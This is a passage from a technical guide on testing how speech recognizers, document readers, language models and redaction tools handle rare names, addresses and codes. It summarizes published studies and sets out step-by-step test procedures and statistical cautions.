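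Leaving out a relevant factor can be just as misleading. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether rewording the instructions changed how models rated job applicants with Black- and white-associated names. The raw results suggested a shift of −0.32 points on a five-point scale, but in that part of the test the two sets of names were on different applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the shift to −0.01. This adjustment removed an effect of the test's design that no real applicant would have experienced.

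Health researchers have a useful way to think about this choice. In *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) ask which differences between groups are "allowable", meaning fair to adjust for when defining a disparity. In their study of uncontrolled high blood pressure, they treat age and sex as allowable, but not neighborhood disadvantage. An earlier paper on this approach, *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019), acknowledges that these choices reflect value judgments about equity.

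For a public-facing tool, it seems fair to adjust for differences the test itself created, such as noisier clips for one group. Name frequency, length and token count are different because they are properties of the names callers actually have. The developer should therefore judge service by the gap before adjusting for these properties, and use the adjusted gap to guide repairs. If these properties explain the whole gap, the remedy is better handling of rare names for everyone. If a large part of the gap remains after adjustment, the developer should look for something specific to group B's names, such as hyphens or unfamiliar sounds.

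Even the unadjusted gap misses some of the people affected. A fifth of group A's callers have rare names and face a 10% error rate, but the gap reflects only group A's average of 3.6%. The report should give the error rate on rare names separately, whatever the gap between groups.

### Mistakes that change the answer

An average error rate can hide people for whom the tool never works. Suppose two tools each get 10% of tests on rare names wrong. One fails on every name a tenth of the time, so a caller who tries again will probably succeed. The other always fails on the same tenth of the names, so callers with those names will never succeed. The correlation between repeated tests of the same name distinguishes the two. NIST illustrates this with two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models' results were fairly consistent for each question, but their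 accuracy was much lower on some questions than on others. On the other set, their results varied more from one attempt to the next. A test report can show the difference by giving the share of names that failed in all five prompts.

Testing many groups, bands and tasks will produce some false alarms. With 36 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one appears significant at the usual 5% level is 84%. Two standard corrections are Holm's, which limits the chance of any false positive, and Benjamini and Hochberg's, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *evalci* applies either one to every comparison run, not just those the tester chooses to report. But corrections also make real gaps harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to protect people. A better approach is to name one main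 comparison before the test starts, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and treat the rest as leads for a follow-up test.

A test can miss a real gap, so a non-significant result does not show that two groups get equal service. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by adding artificial differences to the rankings. They recovered an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but when they added 0.10, the interval around their estimate included zero. A tester can similarly mark an extra 3% of group B's names as wrong and check whether the analysis finds the change. To claim that a tool has no important gap, the tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies below that size.

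When a tester guesses real callers' groups from their names, wrong labels distort the measured gap. Purely random mistakes make two groups look more alike, but mistakes about names are rarely random and can make the gap look larger. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that the tester labels half of the group B callers who have common names as group A. The callers still labeled B mostly have rare names, so group B's apparent error rate rises from 6.8% to 8.0%. Group A's falls to 3.3%, and the apparent gap is 4.7 points instead of the true 3.2. *De-biasing the Bias* (2024) derives formulas for the likely range of this kind of distortion. Asking callers to state their own group, where that is lawful and they are willing, avoids most of the problem.

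Many tools give varying outputs for the same input because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and testers often set it to zero to get steadier results. Miller advises against this unless the tool will run that way in practice, because it can change the tool's accuracy as well as reduce the variation. On the noisy phone line described earlier, a tool that samples from the model's probabilities would occasionally write the rare name correctly, while one at zero temperature never would. Vohra and Ravikiran also note that zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical outputs. The tester should use the same settings the tool will use with callers, run each input several times, and average the runs before comparing names.

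## Testing whether names, addresses and codes are reproduced correctly

OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper-Large has a general word error rate of 14%, but it gets 27% of San Francisco street names wrong. Both figures come from Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about a study. Word error rate hides such failures because it counts every word equally.

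The supplier with the lowest word error rate may therefore not be the best choice. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech systems on 300 recordings containing 1,482 values that software would need exactly, such as reference numbers and addresses. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth on these values, with 84.5% correct. The system that ranked first got 91.8% correct, with a word error rate of 5.9%. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with fewer word errors always got more values right. The benchmark's first version, with 12 systems, reported −0.73. The figure changed after the researchers added systems and stopped counting harmless differences in number format as word errors, so the strength of the link is uncertain. Testers can count wrong values directly instead of relying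 on word error rate.

The share of errors that comes from names depends on the text. *OSynth* (2026) tested meeting transcripts and found that names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of an OpenAI system's errors. In the dictated messages that Mansoor and colleagues used, names were only 3% to 5% of the wrong words, mainly because the messages contained few names. Deepgram's recognizer had an error rate 9.7 percentage points higher on names than on other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its overall word error rate.

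### The San Francisco street names

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) had 78 people in the United States say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names, including Alemany, Junipero Serra and Washington. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong, even though the scoring accepted some misspellings that sound the same, such as "Servantes" for Cervantes. Together AI's post, published 11 days after the paper, gives 39% for the same number of recordings and models without explaining the difference, though its accuracy figures for groups of speakers match the paper's.

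Accuracy was 64% for people who spoke only English and 46% for people whose primary language was not English. Everyone read the same 29 street names, so differences in rarity can't explain the 18-point gap. It most likely reflects pronunciation, including accent and perhaps unfamiliarity with how local people say the names. Measuring the effect of rarity would require comparing accuracy on common names, such as Washington, with accuracy on rare ones, such as Sloat.

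The estimate of the gap is also imprecise, because there were only 19 English-only speakers and 10 whose primary language was not English. The other 49 were multilingual, with English among their primary languages. If accuracy varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 33 points. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) finds that current fairness tests generally lack the speaker diversity needed for firm conclusions. Gaps can also differ between sets of recordings. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the recognizer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 8.0% for both men and women on one public set, but 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men on another.

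To estimate the practical harm, Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcribed names on Google Maps. The locations were on average 2.40 miles from the right place for speakers whose primary language was not English, and 1.26 miles for English-only speakers. These distances come only from Whisper-Base, a much smaller model than Whisper-Large, so they are a poor guide to how a current dispatch line would perform. Together AI also estimates that San Francisco's taxi passengers could lose 43,500 hours and $2.1 million a year to such errors. That estimate uses the error rate for English speakers, which understates the harm in a multilingual city. But it also applies the errors to all of the city's taxi trips, which overstates the harm because many passengers never speak an address to a machine.

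Word lists are a common fix, but the model still got 24% of the street names wrong when the researchers gave it the list of streets. In *OSynth*, a list of workplace terms recovered acronyms such as ARCBUS but improved numbers less, because the workplace documents contained few numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Whisper-Base on synthetic speech. They first cloned the voices of people with foreign accents, but the speech generator replaced the accents with American or British ones. They then generated sentences in other languages that contained the street name, such as "Estoy en Washington", and cut out the name. Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 of these clips, in 16 languages, raised accuracy on the real recordings by 116% for speakers whose primary language was not English and by 60% for multilingual speakers. (The paper's abstract gives nearly 60% for the first group.)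 These gains are relative, so a 116% rise could mean going from 30% correct to 65%.

The improvement was mostly limited to streets in the training clips. When the researchers trained the model on other street names, accuracy on the San Francisco streets rose only from 40% to 46%. Training on every name is possible for a city's streets but not for a clinic's callers, because the clinic can't list the surnames of everyone who might call. In the trial with other street names, the speakers with the worst original results gained most. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since a speaker who did badly with one model partly by chance will tend to score closer to average with another.

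The failed attempt at voice cloning also matters for testing, because a test made from cloned voices may lose the accents that cause errors in real calls.

### Personal names in speech

*AfriNames* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest comparison of sentences with and without rare names. It tested speech recognizers on English sentences read by African speakers. The table gives word error rates for whole sentences.

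| System | No names | Any names, including places and organizations | African names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | 18.7% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Whisper-Medium | 20.6% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.3% | 40.2% | 50.9% |
| Amazon | 27.9% | 42.6% | 55.6% |
| Google | 46.4% | 60.3% | 70.0% |
| Whisper-Medium, fine-tuned | 17.2% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

These systems are old, but the pattern is still informative. The speakers in every column had African accents, so accent alone can't explain why errors doubled or nearly doubled in most rows between the first column and the last. But the sentences may have differed in other ways, and a whole-sentence score doesn't show how many names were correct.

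The individual errors look more like frequency bias. Amazon's service transcribed the names Ifeadigo and Chiamaka as "if you did good" and "she america", replacing rare names with common English words. Whisper-Large transcribed them as "ifeardigun" and "shiamaka", which are also wrong but close enough that a search for similar-sounding names might find the right record.

The result in the last row overstates how much fine-tuning improved Whisper-Medium's recognition of African names. The fine-tuned model did better on sentences with African names than on sentences with no names. However, the researchers had made sentences by inserting names into 140 templates, 200 times each, so the model had probably seen many of the test sentences in training with other names in them. When they isolated the African names, the character error rate fell only from 91% to 70%. Anyone testing a fine-tuned tool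 therefore needs new sentences as well as new names.

A tool can also get more names right while its remaining errors become harder to notice. *Who Are We Talking About?* found that a speech translation system trained on more languages got more names right and left out fewer. But for names from languages still missing from its training, the system put wrong names or other words where it had previously left gaps, which a clerk might have noticed and checked against the recording.

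Current systems handle familiar names in a quiet room nearly as well as other words. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems in October and November 2026, and none did clearly worse on names in quiet English recordings. However, one person read all the names, which were those of people, products and apps, such as Maria and Notion, so the result is weak evidence about a rarer name such as Loewinger.

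It also may not hold in a waiting room, where callers often lower their voices. Four of the systems left out 26% to 32% of the words in whispered messages. One of these, Qwen3-ASR, did so mostly because of a speech detector that the researchers had placed in front of it. Two AssemblyAI models cut off the end of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, with no sign in the text that anything was missing. A surname at the end of a sentence could be lost this way. In a separate test with several people talking in the background, every system's word error rate was at least 38.7%.

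Testers now have better material for rare names than they did in 2023. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) covers more than 100 African accents of English and has a separate category for names. Modulate, a voice technology company, offers a free test set that scores each name individually, though the company includes its own system in the rankings.

### Reference numbers and addresses spoken aloud

VoiceCodeBench is the best available evidence on codes. The researchers invented all its values, so a recognizer could not have learned them in training, just as it could not have learned a newly issued case number. The table pools the results of all 19 systems.

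| Kind of value | Correct |
|---|---|
| Amounts, dates, times, measurements and plain numbers | 93.7% |
| Acronyms, spelled-out strings and specialist terms | 92.1% |
| Reference, product and account numbers | 87.3% |
| Names, phone numbers, and postal and email addresses | 75.3% |
| Commands, file paths and other computer code | 69.1% |
| Web and network addresses | 65.9% |

Systems reproduce simple numbers more accurately than addresses. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reports accuracy of 98% to 99% for dates, plain numbers, percentages, measurements and phone extensions. In VoiceCodeBench, the typical system got 55% of postal addresses right and the best got 77.5%. For email addresses, the figures were 63% and 80%. The benchmark has only 18 names of people or teams, too few to say much about names.

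Most failures involved symbols, separators or the point where a value begins or ends. For example, a system might write "dry run" when the speaker dictated the command "--dry-run". Frequency bias could explain some of these errors, since "dry run" is much more common in ordinary text, but the benchmark doesn't separate this cause from others. A wrong digit in a random case number is harder to explain by frequency bias, because no digit is much more common than the others.

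A tool that gets most single values right can still often make a mistake when a caller must give several. If it gets each value right 92% of the time and errors are independent, it gets five in a row right only 66% of the time. In VoiceCodeBench, which has about five values per recording, the best systems got every value right in 68.7% of recordings. Results may be worse on real calls, because the benchmark's speakers read carefully and announced symbols and capital letters.

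### A test procedure for speech

1. Draw names from the frequency grid, addresses from the area the office serves, and randomly generated codes in the office's own format. Include repeated digits and letters that sound alike, such as B, D and P.
2. Have each volunteer read names from every frequency band. Record each name once as a bare answer ("Loewinger") and once in a sentence. Zhou and colleagues found their speakers online and paid them $15 an hour.
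3. Play the recordings through a real telephone connection, with and without background noise. Include some in a low voice.
4. Write the scoring rules before looking at any output. Accept "212 555 0104" for 212-555-0104, but mark a changed digit, a missing suffix or a wrong unit as an error.
5. Report the share of values that are exactly right and the share of calls in which every value is right.
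6. Run the test with and without any list of patients or streets that the tool uses. Test spelled-out names separately.
7. For each wrong name, record whether the tool wrote a more common name, a misspelling, ordinary words or nothing.

The fourth step matters because systems format numbers differently. Mansoor and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of numbers as words when the script had digits. This is harmless if the clinic's software accepts "seven" for "7". Otherwise, the software can't find the patient's record.

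Public recordings can supplement the office's own. *μ-Bench* (Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues) provides 4,270 short stretches of speech from 250 real customer calls in five languages, at telephone quality. Its main measure counts only errors that change the meaning, such as a wrong digit but not a missing "uh". The team found that error rates in Mandarin could be five times those in English, which is a good reason to test each language the line accepts. The San Francisco recordings are also public, but their terms on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, forbid commercial use, including product development.

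### Names on scanned and handwritten pages

No one seems to have counted how often document-reading models replace a rare surname with a common one. The closest experiment uses ordinary words. Lee, Ak and colleagues (*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, 2026) altered some of the words on printed pages and checked whether 15 systems copied the altered words or restored the originals. One alteration shuffled a word's inner letters, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

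| System | Shuffled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Shuffled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

The paper sometimes describes the third column as a share of all altered words, which makes the problem look far larger than it is. Still, a 1% error rate on clearly printed text would matter in an archive with a million names. Encouragingly, the Gemini result shows that a general-purpose model can transcribe English pages about as faithfully as a traditional recognizer. In Korean, however, alterations raised Gemini-3-Flash's word error rate by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 in English.

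When asked to read a single highlighted word, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, restored the original spelling of 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words in which some letters had been swapped for similar-looking ones. It never restored words made of random letters, presumably because they no longer resembled the originals. Among shuffled words, it restored 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. A short surname one letter away from a common one may therefore be more likely to be changed than a long, distinctive one, even if both are equally rare.

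Random codes are still prone to errors. The model read only 76% of the random-letter words exactly, compared with 96% of unaltered words, and most of its wrong answers were within two characters of the right one. This is a different problem from frequency bias, but an error like this in a file code would still send a clerk to the wrong file.

Changing about 5% of the characters also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words from 0.4% to 2.9%. When its reading of the highlighted word resembled neither the original nor the altered version, it usually gave another prominent word from the same page. On a referral letter, this kind of error could put the doctor's surname in the patient's field.

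Evidence from real documents is mostly anecdotal. In *CHURRO* (2025), a study of reading historical texts, a model changed "Suso" to "Süss", which resembles the common German word for "sweet". But it also changed "Birgittiner" to "Bisittiner", which isn't a word. The study also describes a model that couldn't read an 18th-century Dutch letter and wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter") instead. Standard scores are little help here. *When Low CER is Not Enough* notes that most benchmarks use clean, modern documents, so a high score may partly reflect good guessing from context.

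A tester can adapt the method of Lee and colleagues to surnames:

1. Choose pairs of surnames one or two letters apart, one common and one rare, such as Smith and Smyth.
2. Put each name on an otherwise identical page that also names other people. Print some copies, have several people write others by hand, and scan them at good and poor quality.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the list to read the worst scans. If a person can't tell which name is on the page, the tool should flag it for checking instead of guessing.
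4. Run the pages through the tool and through a traditional recognizer such as Tesseract.
5. Sort the errors into the other name in the pair, a near miss, another name from the page, and anything else.

The next step is to compare how often each name in a pair is misread as the other. For example, in 200 scans of each name, the tool might read Smyth as Smith 24 times and Smith as Smyth 3 times (these numbers are invented). If poor scans were the only cause, the two counts should be roughly equal, unless one letter is easier to misread than the other. If the errors strongly favor the common name across many pairs, that is good evidence that the model's prior is overriding what is on the page. The same comparison works for speech, using names that sound similar but not identical.

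### Copying typed names and codes

Language models can make mistakes even when copying typed text, which should be the easiest of these tasks because the model receives every character. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce long strings exactly. One task used strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Another asked the models to turn a list of measurements into a Python list. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

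Wen and colleagues attribute the errors to repetition rather than rarity. They argue that a model copies by finding an earlier occurrence of the same few characters and writing whatever came next, so it can lose its place if a sequence occurs several times with different continuations. In a further test, they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block, then changed some symbols at random. All three models copied the string less accurately when more of the repetition was left intact.

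Long passages are also harder to copy exactly, because one wrong token makes the whole copy wrong. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that training reduces a model's average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long passage will be copied perfectly. A model that got each token right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would copy 1,000 tokens perfectly only about 90% of the time.

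A ten-character case number is much shorter than any of the strings Wen and colleagues used, so a current model should copy one correctly nearly every time. Errors are more likely in a long table of case numbers that all begin with the same characters, because the model could jump from one row to another.

This test takes little work to prepare because it needs no recordings or scans. A short program can generate 3,000 codes in the office's format, including some with repeated digits, leading zeros, or both the letter O and the number 0. Some should nearly spell a common word, because the model Lee and colleagues examined restored only strings that resembled one. The tester should add typed names with accents, hyphens and apostrophes, and place some items in letters and others in long tables. The tool should then copy them all into the fields it normally fills. If all 3,000 codes are copied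 correctly, the true error rate for codes of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

A program should compare each output with the original character by character, because people easily overlook a swapped digit. It should treat the two ways of storing a letter such as "é" as the same, unless the office's database treats them as different. Every code must appear in the input, because asking for a disease's standard code tests the model's knowledge instead of its copying.

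The tester should also ask the supplier whether the model writes out the code itself. In some designs, the model only marks where the code is and ordinary software copies it. The copy is then always exact, so the tester only needs to check that the model marked the right code.

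## Testing whether names are recognized and redacted

A redaction tool only has to find a name, not write it, which should make rare names easier to handle than in transcription. But the errors can do more harm. If a clinic's tool misses the name Loewinger in a transcript about a miscarriage, everyone who reads the transcript learns who had the miscarriage. The clinic may also share the transcript more freely because it believes no names are left.

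Some tools label the text piece by piece. OpenAI (2026) describes this approach in the model card for Privacy Filter, a small free model. For each token, the model estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. The other 32 cover eight kinds of private information, with four labels each, which mark a token as the start, middle or end of an item or as a complete item. A second step picks the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so an item can't end before it starts. Software then replaces the name in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." with one placeholder and the address with another.

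Other tools have a general-purpose model list the private details or rewrite the text without them. California's prosecutors must make their first charging decision without seeing names or race, and at least half of their offices use bc2, a tool in which GPT-4.1 rewrites police reports. Its developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, counting a report as a failure if even one name, mention of race or description of skin color remained. By this standard, 3.3% of reports failed. The standard is strict, but one visible name is enough to identify someone. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports they processed in 2025. The two sets of reports differ, but staff probably don't notice or report every leak, so counting their complaints can't replace testing the tool.

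### Earlier tests of names from different groups

In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) put 123 first names into the same sentences and checked whether six systems recognized them as people. Five of the six did best on white-associated names. The small version of spaCy, a popular free language-processing library, recognized 77% of white men's names and 30% of Black women's. A system that builds its representation of a word from the letters recognized an invented name, Syedtiastephen, 93% of the time, more often than the names of any real group, while the large version of spaCy recognized it 30% of the time. Unfamiliar names are therefore a much bigger problem for some systems than for others.

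*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested clinical de-identification, the removal of details that could identify patients. It put names into 100 hospital discharge notes and ran the notes through nine tools, including services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most tools had significant gaps by race and by name popularity. For most tools, recall was lower for rarer white-associated names than for more common ones.

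On average, the tools found rare white-associated names more often than more popular Asian-associated ones. This suggests that rarity isn't the only cause, but the way the study measured popularity weakens the comparison. It measured the popularity of first names separately for each gender, so its "rare" white women's names include Glenn, Lyle and Heath. These names are rare for girls but familiar as men's names, so they will have appeared often in a model's training data.

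### Names that look like something else

*Behind the Mask* found that systems often miss given names that are also English words. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, the study that examined Clio, tests a subtler version of this problem. Its benchmark, AmBench, contains more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, Adomite is a recorded surname, and adamite is a mineral. The researchers removed any name that was also the name of a thing or place.

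The researchers tested each name in five short texts that would make sense whether the name belonged to a person or a thing, such as "I eagerly learned about Adomite", followed by a remark about the subject's true nature. GPT-4o drafted the texts, and two people checked them. For comparison, the researchers also tested the 200 most popular American first names of the past century. They told 12 models to list all the personal information in each text and give its type. The table shows how often two of the models and a group of volunteers identified the name as a person's.

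| Names that resemble | Number of names | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndromes | 5,245 | 82% | 97% | 79% |
| Organizations | 3,605 | 59% | 65% | 53% |
| Places | 2,061 | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Bacteria | 677 | 71% | 93% | 77% |
| Minerals | 589 | 12% | 58% | 33% |
| Average, weighted by number of names | | 72% | 86% | |
| Simple average of the five types | | 62% | 82% | 66% |
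| Popular American names | 200 | 97% | 99.6% | 97% |

The weighted average is higher because the researchers happened to find many syndrome-like names, which the models handled well, and few mineral-like ones. Neither average estimates how often a tool would miss names in a clinic, because the mix of names and texts is artificial.

The volunteers' scores are not directly comparable with the models' because the researchers gave the volunteers names that models often got wrong. The scores do show how little evidence the texts contain about whether a name refers to a person. The volunteers also classified 40% of real places, organizations and other things as people, so they were often guessing. But a redaction tool can hide a word like Adomite even when it's unclear whether the word refers to a person.

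Some of the models' errors would not have exposed anyone if the redaction tool hid organizations and places as well as people. GPT-5-mini failed to label 14% of the names as people, but it usually gave them another label, most often "organization", and such a tool would have hidden most of these. Based on the study's breakdown of errors, we calculate that GPT-5-mini left only about 3% of all the names unmarked. However, it left 38% of the mineral-like names unmarked.

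The researchers then gave three models hints. The first hint, to consider whether any unusual phrase might be a name, raised recall by at most 4 percentage points. Adding a solved example that closely resembled the test helped more. With both hints, recall rose from 78% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 86% to 92% for GPT-5-mini and from 84% to 87% for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. Hints probably can't do much better than this, because a real office wouldn't know which example to give.

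AmBench also can't be used to measure how often the hints would make a model hide words that aren't people's names. Every text contained a person's name, and none contained a real mineral or place that a model could hide by mistake. A model that marked every strange word as a name would have scored very well, but in a referral letter it might hide the names of drugs.

Newer models do better without hints. In an addendum, the researchers report overall recall of 92% to 93% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, with almost no false alarms. This is much better than GPT-5, but still about 7 points below the two models' recall on popular names, which they found nearly every time.

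### How far this is frequency bias

AmBench's main comparison can't separate the effect of a name being rare from the effect of it looking like something else. The popular names are common and mostly don't look like anything else, while the other names are mostly rare and all look like something else. To separate the two effects, the benchmark would need rare names that don't look like anything else.

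The researchers compared recall with the number of Google results for each name, a rough guide to its frequency. For names that resemble organizations or bacteria, recall generally rose with frequency. For the other types, it rose in only some models, and for mineral-like names it typically rose slightly and then fell. Recall may fall in such cases because many results are not about people. "Singapor" is a real surname in the benchmark, but most of its occurrences online are probably misspellings of Singapore, and more text of that kind would train a model to treat the string as a place.

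A name's resemblance to other words can mislead a model even when frequency plays no part. The ending "-opoulos" helps a model guess where a surname comes from, but "-ite" makes Adomite harder to recognize as a name because it is a common ending for minerals.

Common names can leak too. When the researchers ran Clio's published summarizing instructions on plain requests to paraphrase the test texts, popular names appeared in 7.6% of the summaries, compared with an average of 3.9% for the five types of ambiguous name. Most of these leaks involved names that are also places, such as Austin and Virginia.

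The best evidence that frequency matters comes from an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who fine-tuned NeuroNER, a de-identification tool, on clinical notes that contained only popular names. Its recall on the test names fell from 95% to 87%, and recall at each level of popularity differed from overall recall by an average of 12 points, up from 3. Fine-tuning on similar notes with a varied set of names raised recall to 98% and cut that difference to about 1 point. None of the test names appeared in either training set. The experiment shows that fine-tuning a tool on a narrow range of names makes it worse at finding others, but it did not test the effect of pretraining.

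### Gaps between groups in recent tools

AmBench doesn't measure ethnic gaps, because the researchers chose the names by spelling and did not label them by group. The most relevant recent study is *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, in which Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on hospital notes with American names, addresses and other identifiers. They then replaced the identifiers with ones typical of speakers of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% to between 75% and 83%, depending on the language:

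| Identifiers | BERT | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| American | 99% | 97% |
| French | 83% | 97% |
| Hindi | 80% | 97% |
| Mandarin | 80% | 96% |
| Spanish | 77% | 95% |
| Bengali | 75% | 96% |

Llama-70B, which was given instructions and an example instead of being fine-tuned, kept its recall partly by redacting too much. In the American notes, a quarter of what it marked was not private. These figures cover addresses, telephone numbers and hospital names as well as people's names, so we can't tell how much of BERT's drop came from names.

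The drop seems to have happened mainly because the models were originally trained only on American identifiers. Unfamiliarity with a particular language explains little of it. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on identifiers from several languages but left out the one they were testing, its recall on that language was still at least 98% in all five cases.

The study also tested names alone by gender and concluded there was no disparity, because the differences in recall were generally below 5 points. That standard is too loose for redaction, because a tool that missed 1% of men's names and 5% of women's would pass despite exposing women's names five times as often.

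OpenAI says its Privacy Filter model may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model on 32 sets of text, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of marked items that were correct. In English customer-support messages, the model scored 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for names. In encyclopedic text, its score for names averaged 0.21 across seven languages written in the Latin alphabet, but was 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

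How the tokenizer splits words doesn't explain these differences well. The model scored 0.27 in Hindi, although its tokenizer splits Hindi words into more pieces than Persian ones. Uppala suspects a lack of training data in some languages. The low scores on encyclopedic text may exaggerate the problem, because Privacy Filter is meant to mark private people and encyclopedias are mostly about public ones. But that would lower the scores in every language, and it doesn't obviously explain why Persian and Ukrainian did so much worse.

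### A test procedure for redaction

1. Decide what counts as a miss. If any part of a name stays visible, such as "Garcia" from Garcia-Martinez, count it. If the tool hides a name under the wrong label, record the mistake separately, since nobody can see the name.
2. Put names from the frequency grid into the office's own kinds of document, including long ones. Xiao and colleagues found that recall fell in longer notes and in notes with more names. Some of the hardest notes had names scattered through lists of medication.
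3. Include names that resemble other words, and vary the form of each name. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark in 25 languages, gives the example of a detector that recognizes "John Smith" but not "J.S." Lowercase names also need testing, because Mishra and colleagues found that some systems missed most of them.
4. Use each name in several documents. Most of the models tested on AmBench recognized at least 10% of the names in some texts but not in others.
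5. Add words that the tool should leave alone, such as drugs, places and the verb "will". In invented medical consultations, Privacy Filter found 82% of the private items, but only 32% of what it marked was private.
6. Compare tools at the same false alarm rate where their settings allow it. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors at a rate of 0.1% on chatbot conversations.
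7. Have a program search the output for every name the tester inserted. Report the share of mentions missed and the share of documents with at least one miss, with confidence intervals clustered by name.

For real documents, which have no list of names to check against, Walia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for missed items and used a sample of human checks to correct for its mistakes. The human checks matter because two language models may overlook the same names.

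The report should pair each type of name with the words the tool could confuse with it. (The numbers below are invented.)

| Type of name | Names missed | Words to leave alone | Words wrongly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, unlike other words (Emily) | 1% | Months and weekdays | 1% |
| Common, one letter from another word (Frances) | 2% | France | 2% |
| Rare, unlike other words (Loewinger) | 3% | Brand names of drugs | 5% |
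| Rare, one letter from another word (Adomite) | 12% | Adamite | 4% |
| Same as another word (Will, Austin) | 7% | The verb "will", the city of Austin | 6% |

In this example, rarity alone adds 2 points to the miss rate and resemblance alone adds 1, but together they add 11. This would suggest that the tool relies on resemblance mainly when the name is rare. The tester should then make the same table for each group of names, because a group with many names like Adomite could have a high miss rate even if the tool rarely missed the group's other names.

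## Testing factual answers about little-known people and rare terms

A tool that transcribes or redacts a name can use the sound or the surrounding sentence as evidence. An assistant asked when a person was born has only the name, so it must get the date from its training or from a search.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguish facts that follow a rule from facts that don't. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can correctly compare 572 with 120,523 even if the two numbers never appeared together in its training data. Birthdays follow no such rule, so training on a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. If someone's birthday appears only in a single obituary, the model has to memorize it from that obituary or guess among 365 dates.

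The kinds of fact that models get wrong fit this distinction. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on six kinds of detail about 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model did best on country of citizenship, which a name often suggests, but 73% of the death dates it gave were in neither of the two reference databases.

### The singleton-rate bound

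Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-pretrained model must make some errors of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The result depends on the singleton rate:

Singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once ÷ all training examples of that kind of fact

The denominator of the singleton rate counts appearances, not distinct facts. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 times in total, once each for 20 people and ten times each for 8 famous people. The singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 birthdays (71%) appear only once.

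The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing: if 20% of the examples so far are singletons, the chance that the next example will be new is about 20%. The predicted errors therefore involve people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, since the model could in principle memorize every birthday that appears there once.

With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model satisfies:

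Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. That approximation is good only when N is very large. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% for 100 million examples and less than 8% for one million.

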